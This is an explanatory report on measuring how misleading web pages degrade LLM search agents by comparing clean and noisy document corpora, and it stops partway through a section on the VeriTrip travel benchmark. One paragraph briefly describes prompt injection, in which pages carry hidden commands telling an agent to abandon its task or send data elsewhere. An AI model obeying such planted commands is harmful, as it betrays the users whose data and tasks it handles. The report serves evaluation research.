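# How Misleading Web Content Affects LLM Search Agents, and How Clean-versus-Noisy Corpus Comparisons Measure It

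## Search agents, contradictory sources and how retrieval is scored

A search agent is a large language model that queries a search engine, reads the results, and searches again if needed before answering a question or writing a plan. Companies sell such systems as "deep research" assistants, and users often act on their conclusions without checking the sources.

Some of those sources are out of date, some are wrong, and some contradict better ones. To measure the harm, researchers give an agent the same tasks with two versions of a fixed document collection, or corpus. The noisy version contains misleading documents and the clean version does not. Researchers then calculate how much the share of correct answers drops with the noisy corpus. Published drops range from less than one percentage point to 88 points. These results could mean that misleading documents cause moderate and uneven losses,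 or that a single plausible false page can make a capable agent answer wrongly. Judging between these readings requires some knowledge of how agents search, what kinds of documents they encounter, and how researchers score retrieval.

### The search loop

*DRNOISE* (2026) is a benchmark of 100 research questions. In one, the agent must name the supplier whose safety certificate was still valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three deliveries that month all arrived on schedule. No single true document gives the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory with certification entries and shipment records.

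The agent might begin with the query "supplier safety certification March 2024". The search tool returns a ranked list of documents, each with a snippet, or short excerpt. If a snippet looks promising but incomplete, the agent can open the document, if the experimenters have given it a tool for that. It then uses what it has read to write the next query. For example, after finding a supplier's code, V-73, in the directory, it can search for shipments under that code. The loop ends when the model produces a turn with no search request, which the software around the model treats as the final answer.

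Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, write the loop formally. At turn *t* the model receives a context

*C*ₜ = [*I*, *x*, *y*₀, *O*₀, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *O*ₜ₋₁]

where *I* is the instructions and tool descriptions, *x* is the question, each *y* is an earlier output of the model, and each *O* is the set of results that followed it. From this context the model generates *y*ₜ, which either calls a tool or answers. Nothing in this basic loop removes an old result, so a false snippet from the second search is still in the context when the model writes its answer. Nor does a separate component check whether the evidence suffices. The model that reads the results also decides when to stop.

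Models differ widely in how many searches they run. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues counted about 22 searches per question for OpenAI's GPT-5 and fewer than one for the open model Qwen3-32B, although both had the same instruction to use the search tool.

The retriever produces the ranked list, and two kinds are most common. BM25, the classic keyword method, scores a document by the query words it contains. Rare words count for more, each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and a correction keeps long documents from ranking high just because they are long. An embedding retriever uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and ranks documents by how closely their vectors match the query's. It can connect "punctual vendor" with a log of on-time deliveries even if the two share no words.

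The choice of retriever matters a good deal. When Chen and colleagues fed whole questions to each retriever, BM25 placed 1.2 per cent of the human-verified evidence documents in the top five results, and the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B placed 14.5 per cent. An agent closes much of that gap by rewriting its queries, but GPT-5 still answered only 55.9 per cent of questions correctly with BM25, compared with 70.1 per cent with the embedding model.

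Both methods measure how closely a page resembles the query, without checking whether the page is true. A false page that restates the question and answers it directly resembles the query very closely, often more closely than the scattered records that would refute it. With embedding retrieval on the noisy corpus, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 retrieved the planted false page in all 100 *DRNOISE* tasks.

Experimenters also set a cut-off *k*, and the agent sees only the top *k* documents for each query. Chen and colleagues set *k* to 5 and showed the agent the first 512 tokens (word fragments) of each document, and *DRNOISE* uses the same settings. A misleading page that enters the top five pushes another document out.

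### Why experimenters freeze the corpus

Live web search is more realistic than a fixed corpus, but it is poorly suited to measurement. Pages appear, change and disappear between runs, and commercial search services do not disclose how they rank results. Benchmark answers also leak onto the web, where an agent can find them. To compare clean and noisy conditions, the experimenter must also be able to remove a document and know that nothing else in the collection has changed, which is impossible on the live web.

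BrowseComp-Plus is the standard frozen collection. It builds on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to have short, checkable answers that are hard to find. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it search the web for pages supporting each clue. Fourteen student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking the results. They marked the passages that justified each clue, searched for replacements where the evidence fell short, and confirmed that a person could answer the whole question from the documents together. The and final set contains 830 of the original questions.

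To make the search hard, the team added "hard negatives", documents that resemble the evidence but are not part of it. They had a language model split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent those to Google, and collected up to 100 results for each. The corpus holds 100,195 documents. Each question has, on average, 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the final answer, and about 76 hard negatives.

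Two checks suggest that the evidence labels are sound. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled evidence for each question, it answered 93.5 per cent correctly, and annotators confirmed that the documents contained the answers to the rest. The best agents now reach similar accuracy by searching. With the search software of Vuong and colleagues, GPT-5.4 reached 94.9 per cent accuracy and retrieved 94.5 per cent of the evidence documents. Such a high baseline is useful for studying misleading pages, since a large drop from it is unlikely to be because the tasks are too difficult.

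But the collection has limits as a clean baseline. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, some documents surely contain useful evidence that nobody labelled. Their procedure also didn't separate accurate hard negatives from inaccurate ones, so a page that Google returned for a sub-query may be merely irrelevant, or it may give a wrong date. In an experiment built on this corpus, "clean" therefore means only that the corpus contains no documents the experimenters know to be misleading.

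A hundred thousand documents gathered around 830 questions are also much easier to search than the web. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, moved questions from BrowseComp-Plus and three other benchmarks onto ClimbMix, a frozen collection of 553 million documents assembled for training language models, without these questions in view. On the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions that they could fully support there, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0 per cent with search and 52.5 per cent without it. The score without search is a reason for caution about any clean-versus-noisy test on public questions, because an agent that already knows the answer can use it to reject a false page, and its resistance may owe little to how it handles evidence.

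### Kinds of document, and kinds of disagreement

A supporting document contains evidence needed for the correct answer or plan, but not necessarily the answer itself. In the supplier task, the entry that links a code to a company name is a supporting document because the agent cannot get from the code to the company without it.

A misleading document looks relevant but contains false or outdated information that bears on the task. In the supplier task, the misleading document is a short trade-publication review that wrongly names Orison Fabrication as the company that met both conditions. The records point to Brindle Components.

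Outdated pages belong in this class because an agent that reports their content as current is wrong, even though the content was once true. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues at Google, 2025) gives the example of a search for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, which returned 35, 37 and 38 depending on when each page was written.

Irrelevant documents either have no bearing on the question or share its topic without helping to answer it. For the question of when the Titanic set sail, Cattan and colleagues classify a page about the ship dropping anchor in Ireland the next day as irrelevant rather than conflicting. A neutral document adds no conflicting claim, and an experimenter uses it to replace a misleading document so that both versions of the corpus stay the same size.

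Irrelevant passages can still do some harm. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) scores a passage by the probability that a model, given that irrelevant passage, answers the question when it should abstain. Passages differ on this score for the same question, so experimenters have reason to choose their neutral documents carefully.

Sources honestly disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes because the research itself conflicts, and a good response describes the dispute. Other conflicts are only apparent. Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of separate divisions and the release of early cars. An agent that reads only snippets would see a contradiction where there is none. A clean-versus-noisy comparison suits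 neither situation because it needs a settled answer to count errors against.

Cattan and colleagues had experts classify the search results for 458 queries along these lines:

| Relation among the sources | Queries | Appropriate response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
| Complementary answers, all possibly correct | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Present the dispute neutrally |
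| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the recent source |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the false source |

The team found only five cases of misinformation, even though it drew its queries from datasets known for conflicts. It attributes this to search engines demoting bad pages, so that few reach the top ten. The counts depend on the choice of queries, so they don't estimate how common each type of conflict is on the web. They do explain why researchers who study false pages mostly write their own, since a natural sample contains too few.

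Models still have trouble telling the categories apart. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, reran the classification with current systems. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right category for 70.0 per cent of 406 test queries, and eleven smaller models built for quick classification scored between 50.0 and 67.0 per cent. All of them failed on the misinformation category, but it had only four test cases, so that result carries little weight. An agent that mistakes an outdated page for one side of a current debate will report both figures when it should drop the outdated one.

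Misleading documents also differ from pages used for prompt injection, which carry hidden instructions to the agent, such as a command to ignore its task or send data somewhere. The attack works if the model treats this text as an order. A filter can look for such commands, and a designer can limit what the agent may do in response to them. The false pages in *DRNOISE* contain no commands and read like ordinary business reports, which could also mislead a human reader in a hurry. The agent can catch the error only by comparing the claim with other evidence.

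### Precision and recall at three levels

Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved documents that are supporting documents, and retrieval recall is the share of all supporting documents that the search retrieved. What they measure depends on which set of documents is counted, and studies of search agents use at least three such sets.

The smallest case is a single result list. Suppose there are four supporting documents, A to D, and the cut-off is five results. The table shows the list for one query before and after two misleading documents, X and Y, are added to the corpus.

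| Rank | Clean corpus | Noisy corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supporting A | Misleading X |
| 2 | Supporting B | Supporting A |
| 3 | Irrelevant | Supporting B |
| 4 | Supporting C | Misleading Y |
| 5 | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |

The clean list holds three supporting documents, so precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and recall is 3/4 = 0.75. In the noisy list, X and Y push document C and one irrelevant page below the cut-off. Precision falls to 2/5 = 0.40 and recall to 2/4 = 0.50, even though the retriever still ranks A above B and B above C.

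An agent can recover from this by searching again, so the whole session is usually more informative to measure. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues pool the results of every search an agent makes for a question, count each distinct document once, and compute both ratios on the pool.

Session recall can fall even if the ranking of the supporting documents doesn't change. Suppose that on the clean corpus the agent runs the query above and then a second one, which returns D, two documents it has already seen, and two new irrelevant ones. The agent has retrieved all four supporting documents, so session recall is 1.00. Now suppose a misleading page replaces an irrelevant one at rank five in the first list. A, B and C keep their ranks, and the recall of that list is still 0.75. But the misleading page offers a direct answer, and the agent accepts it without running the second query, so session recall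 ends at 0.75.

Precision is instead higher in the noisy session. The longer clean session gathered eight distinct documents, four of them supporting, for a precision of 0.50, while the shorter noisy session gathered five, three of them supporting, for 0.60. An agent that stops searching early can look more precise, so session precision needs to be read alongside recall and the number of searches.

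Real agents show this pattern. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches on the clean corpus and 4.5 on the noisy one. Each task has two separate chains of records that lead to the right answer. The agent retrieved at least one complete chain in 45 of 100 clean runs and 16 of 100 noisy runs, although every run turned up at least one true record. Early stopping probably accounts for part of this decline, but it is unclear how much, because the added page can also change the rankings and the wording of later queries.

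An agent can answer most questions correctly even when its session recall is low. On the large ClimbMix collection, GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 17.2 per cent of the relevant documents for questions from HotpotQA, an older benchmark, and still answered 94.6 per cent correctly. Many documents in so large a collection repeat the same fact, and an agent needs each fact only once. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore also report the share of reasoning steps for which the agent retrieved at least one supporting document, which was 90.2 per cent in the same test. Their precision figures can be too low because unjudged documents count as non-relevant.

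The last level is the evidence behind the final output. An agent may retrieve a document without using it, so Chen and colleagues ask the agent to cite its sources, and they compute the share of all evidence documents that it cites. For GPT-5 with the embedding retriever, session recall was 79.0 per cent and citation recall was 61.1 per cent. In the worked example, an agent that receives the noisy list and cites only A and X in its answer has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/4 at this level.

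Of the three levels, use is the closest to the harm and the hardest to observe, and citations are an imperfect record of it. A model can rely on a page without citing it, or cite a page that did not affect its answer. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B retrieved about the same share of the evidence, 50.8 and 52.6 per cent. Opus 4 cited more of it, yet gpt-oss-120B answered more questions correctly, 42.9 per cent against 36.1.

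### Why precision has to follow support

All these figures depend on labels that mark which documents count as hits, and those labels usually don't record whether a document is true. TREC, the long-running series of retrieval evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set this pattern. Its working definition, on NIST's *Data* page, counts a document as relevant if someone writing a report on the topic would use the information in it. The four-point scale in *Judging the Judges* (2025), a collection of relevance labels produced by language models, reserves its top grade for a passage that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer, which a fluent but false page can appear to do.

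Under such labels, X and Y in the worked example count as hits because they are on topic and answer the question. The noisy list then has four hits out of five, so its precision is 0.80, up from 0.60 on the clean corpus, even though the evidence is worse. If precision counts only supporting documents, it falls to 0.40, which correctly reflects the decline.

TREC's (2021) guidelines for its Health Misinformation Track tell assessors to mark a page as useful whether or not they believe it, on the grounds that searchers do not recognise misinformation and find it useful. Assessors separately record whether the page favours the medical treatment in question and how credible it is. Clarke, Maistro and Smucker used these labels to build a scale from 12 to −3 in *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*. Useless pages score 0 and incorrect pages score below zero, with the most credible-looking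 incorrect pages scoring lowest.

They then measured how closely each search system's ranking matched an ideal ordering of the helpful pages and, separately, of the harmful ones. Plain BM25 scored 0.122 for helpful pages and 0.144 for harmful ones, so it was slightly better at finding the harmful pages. When one team reordered the BM25 results with a neural model trained to judge relevance, better topical matching raised both scores, to 0.195 for helpful pages and 0.153 for harmful ones. The systems that cut the harmful score to about 0.04 used questions that people had first rewritten to match the known correct answer.

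Counting only supporting documents removes the false hits, but precision still gives a misleading page and an irrelevant one the same value, zero. If two irrelevant pages replaced X and Y, the noisy list would still score 0.40, though the agent reading it would face a much smaller risk of being misled. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a measure that subtracts for distracting passages, weighted by their position in the list, and so would score the two cases differently. Experiments on clean and noisy corpora more often keep the standard precision measure and compare answer accuracy between the two corpora. Some also measure conditional deference, the rate at which an agent that was right on the clean corpus gives the planted false value on the noisy one.

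## How to compare a clean corpus with a noisy one of the same size

Accuracy can drop from the clean corpus to the noisy one for at least two reasons. The agent may accept a false claim, or the misleading documents may push useful ones out of the search results, which true documents can also do. To measure how much of the harm comes from the falsehood, an experimenter has to vary one of these effects while holding the other constant.

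### Deletion, replacement, addition and rank insertion

A noisy corpus has three parts, written *B* + *T* + *M*. *T* is the set of supporting documents, *M* is the set of misleading documents, and *B* is the background, meaning everything else.

In a deletion design, the experimenter removes *M* and compares the noisy corpus with *B* + *T*. In a replacement design, the experimenter replaces *M* with *N*, the same number of neutral documents, and compares the noisy corpus with *B* + *T* + *N*. In *VeriTrip*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) used replacement to make the clean corpus for their travel-planning benchmark.

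An addition design starts from *B* + *T* and adds *M*. It compares the same two corpora as a deletion design, so the arithmetic is the same. Experimenters have usually written the misleading documents they add, so they know exactly what each one claims, whereas to delete misleading documents they have to find them in an existing collection and may miss some. *DRNOISE* uses an addition design with one false page per task.

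Some invented figures show what each comparison can identify. Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks with three corpora:

| Corpus | Contents | Success rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | *B* + *T* + *M* | 50% |
| After replacement | *B* + *T* + *N* | 58% |
| After deletion | *B* + *T* | 62% |

If *S* stands for the success rate, the full loss splits into two parts:

*S*(*B*+*T*) − *S*(*B*+*T*+*M*) = [*S*(*B*+*T*+*N*) − *S*(*B*+*T*+*M*)] + [*S*(*B*+*T*) − *S*(*B*+*T*+*N*)]

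12 points = 8 points + 4 points

The corpora in the first bracket are the same size and differ only in whether the extra documents are misleading or neutral, so those 8 points are the effect of false content. Neither corpus in the second bracket contains a misleading document, but one has more documents competing for places in the results, so those 4 points are the effect of crowding.

For the same agent and the same misleading documents, a study that only deletes would report a loss of 12 points, and a study that only replaces would report 8. Published losses from the two designs are therefore not directly comparable. "False content" here covers everything the agent does differently because of the false claim, including believing it, stopping early, or writing worse queries.

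In a rank-insertion design, the experimenter changes the list of results instead of the corpus, placing a chosen document at a chosen position regardless of what the retriever would have returned. The Synthetic Web benchmark inserts a false page, while *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) inserted a true page containing the answer. When the agents searched unaided, that page appeared in their results in 31 to 44 per cent of episodes, depending on the model and on whether it had a hint. When the page was fixed at the top of the first results, it was visible in every episode, but the agents still opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46 per cent of them. Accuracy rose by 22 points for Qwen3.5 (95 per cent confidence interval 6 to 38) and by 10 points for Nemotron (−4.1 to 25), though the Nemotron interval is compatible with no effect.

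So rank insertion measures the effect of a document once the agent sees it, but not how often the agent would see it. If a false page lowers the score by 40 points whenever it appears, and an ordinary search would return it in a quarter of tasks, the loss in ordinary use is about 10 points. (These figures are invented too.) A variant keeps the documents fixed and changes only their order. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), the first page of results always contained one document supporting the wrong answer, one supporting the right answer and one neutral document. The experimenters swapped the positions of the two non-neutral documents. Since the agent received the same text either way, any difference had to come from the order.

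### Why the number of documents matters

Agents can do worse in a larger collection even if nobody has planted anything in it. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested agents on finding every document that met some condition, such as every medical paper reporting a given side effect. It used ten collections of up to 291,000 documents and ran the same tasks on random subsets of each. As the subsets grew from 10 per cent of the collection to all of it, average recall fell from 80.0 to 48.4 per cent for an OpenAI agent running GPT-6.1 Sol, and from 84.3 to 53.1 per cent for one running GPT-6 Astra. Recall for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fell only from 84.2 to 81.2 per cent. Precision changed little; for Opus 5.5, it went from 62.1 to 58.4 per cent.

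The gap between the agents comes from how they searched. The OpenAI agents read a sample of documents, used it to write filtering rules, and ran them on the rest. They read less of the collection as it grew. On the largest task, GPT-6.1 Sol had most of the text of 4,510 documents in view when the collection was a quarter of its full size, but only 1,338 when it was full size. Opus 5.5 usually split the collection among sub-agents, which did much of the reading. This used 2.56 times as many tokens as the collection contained.

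These losses don't carry over directly to the search agents in this report. The agents in *MExAS* had a command line instead of a ranked list of results, and the number of documents they had to find grew with the collection. An agent that needs three records to answer one question faces a different problem. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) ran a closer test, expanding the BrowseComp-Plus corpus from 100,000 documents to a million by adding long educational articles, without planting any false pages. Accuracy fell from 77 to 69 per cent for an agent that searched with BM25. Three agents that combined ranked search with direct text matching lost 2 to 5 points.

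Those losses came from adding 900,000 documents, while a typical experiment on misleading pages adds or removes a handful. On that evidence, the change in total size is far too small to matter. A few pages can still crowd the agent's results, though, because the results list is short. One page added to a corpus of 100,000 makes it 0.001 per cent larger, but if that page ranks among the top five results, it makes up 20 per cent of what the agent sees for that query. Two corpora of the same size can therefore crowd the agent's results to very different degrees.

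### Matching the replacements

Suppose an experimenter replaces false reviews of suppliers with the same number of recipes. The corpora are equal in size, but no query about suppliers will return a recipe. Other pages take the places the false reviews held in the search results, just as if the experimenter had deleted the reviews. In the invented example, success after replacement would be 62 per cent instead of 58. The experimenter would then attribute all 12 points to false content, including the 4 caused by crowding.

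To avoid this, the neutral documents should match the misleading ones in topic, length and how highly the retriever scores them. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of topic by giving models a source document that answered a question, surrounded by two or four other documents that did not. In one condition, the other documents were on the same topic as the source. In another, they came from the sets chosen for other questions, so they had about the same length and origin but usually a different topic.

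OpenAI's gpt-5-mini answered 76.3 per cent of questions correctly with the source alone, 74.8 per cent with four off-topic documents added, and 70.7 per cent with four on-topic documents added. Luo and colleagues compared the same questions across conditions and found that on-topic documents lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones did, by 3 points with two documents and 4.1 points with four. The pooled result was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016). The pattern was weaker in the other two models, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better with four on-topic documents than with four off-topic ones. The models also received everything in one prompt and did no searching. Still, some studies report a total effect of a few points for misleading content, so an off-topic replacement could account for a good part of a small measured effect.

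*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares five generated passages that give a wrong answer with five passages taken from other questions, without any restriction on topic. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of being on topic.

Length matters because longer documents use up more of the model's context, and because BM25 adjusts its scores for length. The retrieval score matters most, since it decides whether a document reaches the agent. To match it, the experimenter can take the queries that agents wrote during noisy runs, note the ranks at which the misleading documents appeared, and choose neutral documents that rank near them for the same queries. The experimenter can then report how often each set appeared in the results. If the misleading documents appeared in 90 per cent of tasks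 and their replacements in 30 per cent, the estimated effect of false content is too high, because it includes some of the effect of pushing other documents out of the results.

A perfect match is probably impossible. Retrievers rank pages higher when they answer the question outright, so the best neutral document will often rank a little lower than the misleading one. One remedy is to cut only the false claim from the misleading page. This preserves the topic, the style and most of the length, but it may still lower the page's rank.

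Another option is to control the results list directly. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) fixed the list at ten documents and varied how many were fabricated. Without interaction between agents, models accepted the false claim in 88.1 per cent of cases when one document was fabricated, and in at least 98 per cent when five or more were. The length of the list can't explain the increase, because it never changed. But each fabricated document replaced another document, and if that document was a true account of the same event, the model lost evidence as well as gaining a falsehood. A fixed list separates these two effects only if the experimenter also keeps the documents that support the true account.

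### When falsehood and size change together

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested how contradictions in a corpus affect retrieval in *SPARSECL*, an early comparison of clean and corrupted corpora. They had GPT-4 write the contradictions, but its prose was easy to tell apart from human writing, so a model could have learned to separate true passages from false ones by style alone. To prevent this, they created a baseline corpus by replacing each original answer passage with three GPT-4 paraphrases of it. They then added three GPT-4 contradictions for each answer.

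NDCG@10 scores retrieval from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the right documents rank near the top of the first ten results. It fell from 0.676 to 0.567 on questions from HotpotQA and from 0.435 to 0.381 on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries. The paraphrase baseline controlled well for style but not for the number of documents on the same subject. The corrupted corpus had three more of these per answer than the baseline, and any of them could take a place in the top ten. Three extra passages on that subject with no false claims would also have pushed some of the paraphrases down.

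The team then cleaned the corpus by removing, for each answer, the three passages that looked most like contradictions of a paraphrase known to be true. Scores recovered to 0.652 and 0.414. Deleting passages reversed both the falsehood and the crowding, so we can't tell which mattered more. The test also covered only retrieval, with no model answering questions from the results, so the figures don't show how many answers would have changed.

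*A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (González and Díaz, September 2026) has a similar gap. González and Díaz built four small corpora for a system that retrieves passages once and then answers. The clean corpus had five documents, one each on physics, medicine, history, geography and biology. The conflict corpus had the same five plus an altered copy of each. One altered copy gave the speed of light as 250,000 km/s instead of 299,792 km/s. Of the other two corpora, one contained badly structured documents and the other a mixture of all these types.

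Across 25 questions, the average "answer consistency" score was 0.984 with the clean corpus and 0.878 with the conflict corpus. But the conflict corpus was twice as large, and every true document in it had a near-duplicate. The model received an average of 2.60 passages per question with the conflict corpus and 1.40 with the clean one. The contradictions, the extra text and the duplication could each have lowered the score. González and Díaz acknowledge that the corpora differ in size and redundancy, and they kept only one run per question.

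Their score is a language model's rating of how well the answer agrees with the retrieved passages, not of its accuracy, so it can fall whenever one of those passages contradicts a correct answer. On a question about the speed of light, the system gave the right figure but scored 0.41. A third corpus of ten documents, with each altered copy replaced by a faithful paraphrase of the original, would have helped. It would match the conflict corpus in size and duplication and differ only in the false values.

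### The procedure step by step

A sound comparison goes roughly as follows.

1. Freeze the documents and the answer key on the same date. A saved page keeps its content, but an answer key that someone wrote earlier or later may not fit it. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, checked the answer keys of benchmarks about fast-changing facts. Changes in the world accounted for 86 per cent of the annotation errors. In most of these cases the answer itself had changed, and in the others the cited page no longer supported it.

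2. Label the documents for each task as supporting, misleading or background. The labels have to be specific to the task, because last year's price list misleads an agent asked for today's price and supports one asked for last year's. It is also worth searching the corpus for the claims themselves, since the same fact often appears on several pages. Hu and colleagues found that their automatic diagnosis sometimes reported missing evidence when another retrieved page contained the same information. False claims have copies too, and a copy left behind makes the clean corpus less clean than its label.

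3. Remove the misleading documents, after checking what else they contain. A travel page with the wrong opening hours may be the only page with the right address. If the address disappears too, the clean corpus becomes harder in a way that has nothing to do with falsehood, and the measured harm will be too small. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) shows how much missing documents can distort a comparison. Search agents trained with a Wikipedia collection that lacked many of the necessary pages scored 2 to 6 points lower than agents trained with a repaired version, and the ranking of training methods changed. When the researchers restricted training to questions answerable from both versions, the gap shrank to 0.28 points. Links to removed pages cause trouble as well. In *HERA* (2026), a test of agents that run quantum-device experiments, the researchers removed part of the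 reference library. They then had to edit mentions of it out of the prompt and the remaining documents, and they wrote a different task brief. The two conditions ended up differing in more than the library.

4. Put in the same number of neutral documents, matched as described above.

5. Check that the replacements add no new conflict and don't give away the answer. Luo and colleagues had a model try to answer each question from the title and abstract of a candidate document, and rejected the candidate if the model succeeded. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) audited 100 pairs of an added document and a query. Half of the pairs used the query that best matched the document, where a hidden answer was most likely. The audit found no relevant documents among the 100, and 91 that were plainly irrelevant. Zero in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of about 3 per cent,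 so an experiment with hundreds of replacements may need a larger audit.

6. Rebuild the search index for each corpus. BM25 gives a word a weight of about ln(1 + (*D* − *d* + 0.5)/(*d* + 0.5)), where *D* is the number of documents and *d* is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 100,000 documents, cutting *d* from 6 to 5 raises the weight from 9.64 to 9.81, which is negligible. In a corpus of ten documents, cutting *d* from 6 to 3 raises it from 0.53 to 1.15. In small corpora, then, swapping documents can reorder the results for pages that nobody touched. Embedding retrievers score each page separately and mostly avoid this problem.

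7. Confirm that the agent can still retrieve the truth. Running one fixed list of queries on both indexes shows whether the supporting documents have moved, and by how much. Some movement is part of the effect under study, but a supporting document that has vanished from the clean index is a mistake.

8. Keep the conditions apart. An agent that can reach saved results, notes or files from an earlier run may meet a false page that its corpus no longer contains. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), the researchers started each trial in a fresh conversation and a temporary workspace, and stopped the software from finding other files. They also randomised the order of the trials. File names need the same care, as a document called "false_summary_12" would give the game away. *DRNOISE* uses neutral codes that reveal nothing about a document's role.

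9. Run identical tasks several times with each corpus. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of agents on software tasks. Depending on which single run they picked, the score of the same agent varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's sampling to its least random level didn't remove the variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that 42 per cent of the agent configurations it tested finished the task in some runs and failed to finish in others.

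10. Analyse the results in pairs, task by task.

### Analysing the results in pairs

Some tasks are hard with any corpus and others are easy, so comparing each task's results on the two corpora removes this variation from the estimate. The standard test for yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed between corpora. If *b* tasks went from right to wrong and *c* went from wrong to right, the statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

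Take the invented rates of 58 and 50 per cent, and suppose they come from 100 tasks with one run each:

| | Right on the noisy corpus | Wrong on the noisy corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Right after replacement | 45 | 13 |
| Wrong after replacement | 5 | 37 |

Here *b* is 13 and *c* is 5. The other 82 tasks came out the same both times and are not used in the test. The statistic is 8² / 18 = 3.56, which gives a *p*-value of 0.059. With so few changed tasks, it is safer to calculate the probability exactly. If misleading documents made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 would be 0.096. So an 8-point loss on 100 tasks is weak evidence that misleading documents made a difference, by the usual standard of 0.05.

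The two success rates alone aren't enough to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. If 9 tasks had gone from right to wrong and 1 from wrong to right, the rates would still be 58 and 50 per cent, but the exact *p*-value would be 0.021. Studies should therefore publish the four counts as well as the averages. Running the clean corpus twice also helps, because the number of tasks that change between two identical runs shows how much switching happens by chance.

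Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference δ:

*N*\* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² σ² / δ²

The *z* terms depend on how much risk of error the experimenter accepts. For a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, their squared sum is about 7.85. The variance σ² is the share of tasks that changed, minus δ². In the example, 18 per cent of tasks changed and δ is 0.08, so the experimenter needs about 213 tasks. Detecting the 4-point effect of crowding would take about 875 tasks if the same share changed. That is more than the 830 questions in BrowseComp-Plus and nearly nine times as many as *DRNOISE* has. The number of tasks needed to separate false content from crowding may be one reason few studies attempt it. Kotawala also warns that three of five common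 formulas and calculators give about half the correct number if the user applies the usual pairing adjustment to their output.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) advises averaging repeated runs of a task into one score, and reports that using five or more runs makes the estimate considerably more stable. Treating five runs of 100 tasks as 500 independent observations would make the margin of error too small, because runs of the same task tend to have similar results.

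Experimenters usually get a margin of error from these averages with a bootstrap by task. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep every run of each drawn task with every corpus. They calculate the loss from this sample, then repeat the process thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results. If the experiment includes all three corpora, each sample gives estimates of the effects of both false content and crowding, so both get an interval.

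If several tasks depend on the same documents, the experimenter should sample them as a group. One outdated price list might make five tasks fail, and those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. Grouping can change the conclusion. When Kotawala accounted for the 14 subject categories in MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, the number of pairs of adjacent models in the top ten that the benchmark could not reliably separate rose from four to six out of nine.

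The largest effects are clear without these statistics. In one *DRNOISE* run with GPT-5.4, 69 of 100 tasks went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, which chance could not plausibly explain. The statistics matter for losses of a few points, because Bjarnason and colleagues saw differences at least that large between runs of the same agent with nothing changed.

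## The view that misleading documents cause moderate and uneven losses

An agent that plans a trip or writes a report uses dozens of facts, and most pages in a real collection are right about most of them. On the moderate view, a few misleading pages therefore introduce a few errors, and the damage depends on the agent and on what the experimenter scores. VeriTrip, a travel-planning benchmark published by Xu, Tian and colleagues in May 2026, provides the best direct support. Its tasks are long and realistic, and its clean and noisy corpora are about the same size, so crowding should explain little of the loss.

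### How VeriTrip builds and checks a travel plan

VeriTrip's frozen corpus contains 8,210 documents about 15 tourist cities in China and the United States. Xu, Tian and colleagues took hotel, flight and attraction pages from booking sites, and Chinese train times from the national railway's site. They added travel guides from the social network RedNote, keeping only long posts with more than 100 likes.

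A language model wrote most of the 228 queries based on guides in the corpus, and people checked that the corpus contained enough to answer each one. In one example, a photographer in Guangzhou wants to take a high-speed train to Hangzhou for 28 to 30 October 2025, see West Lake and Lingyin Temple, and eat Longjing shrimp. Some queries include a cropped photograph of a sight instead of its name, and the agent can identify the sight with an image-search tool.

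The agent searches separately for guides, transport, hotels, attractions and restaurants. Each text search returns ten snippets of at most 100 tokens. The agent then writes the plan in JSON, with a named field for each detail, such as a departure time or ticket price.

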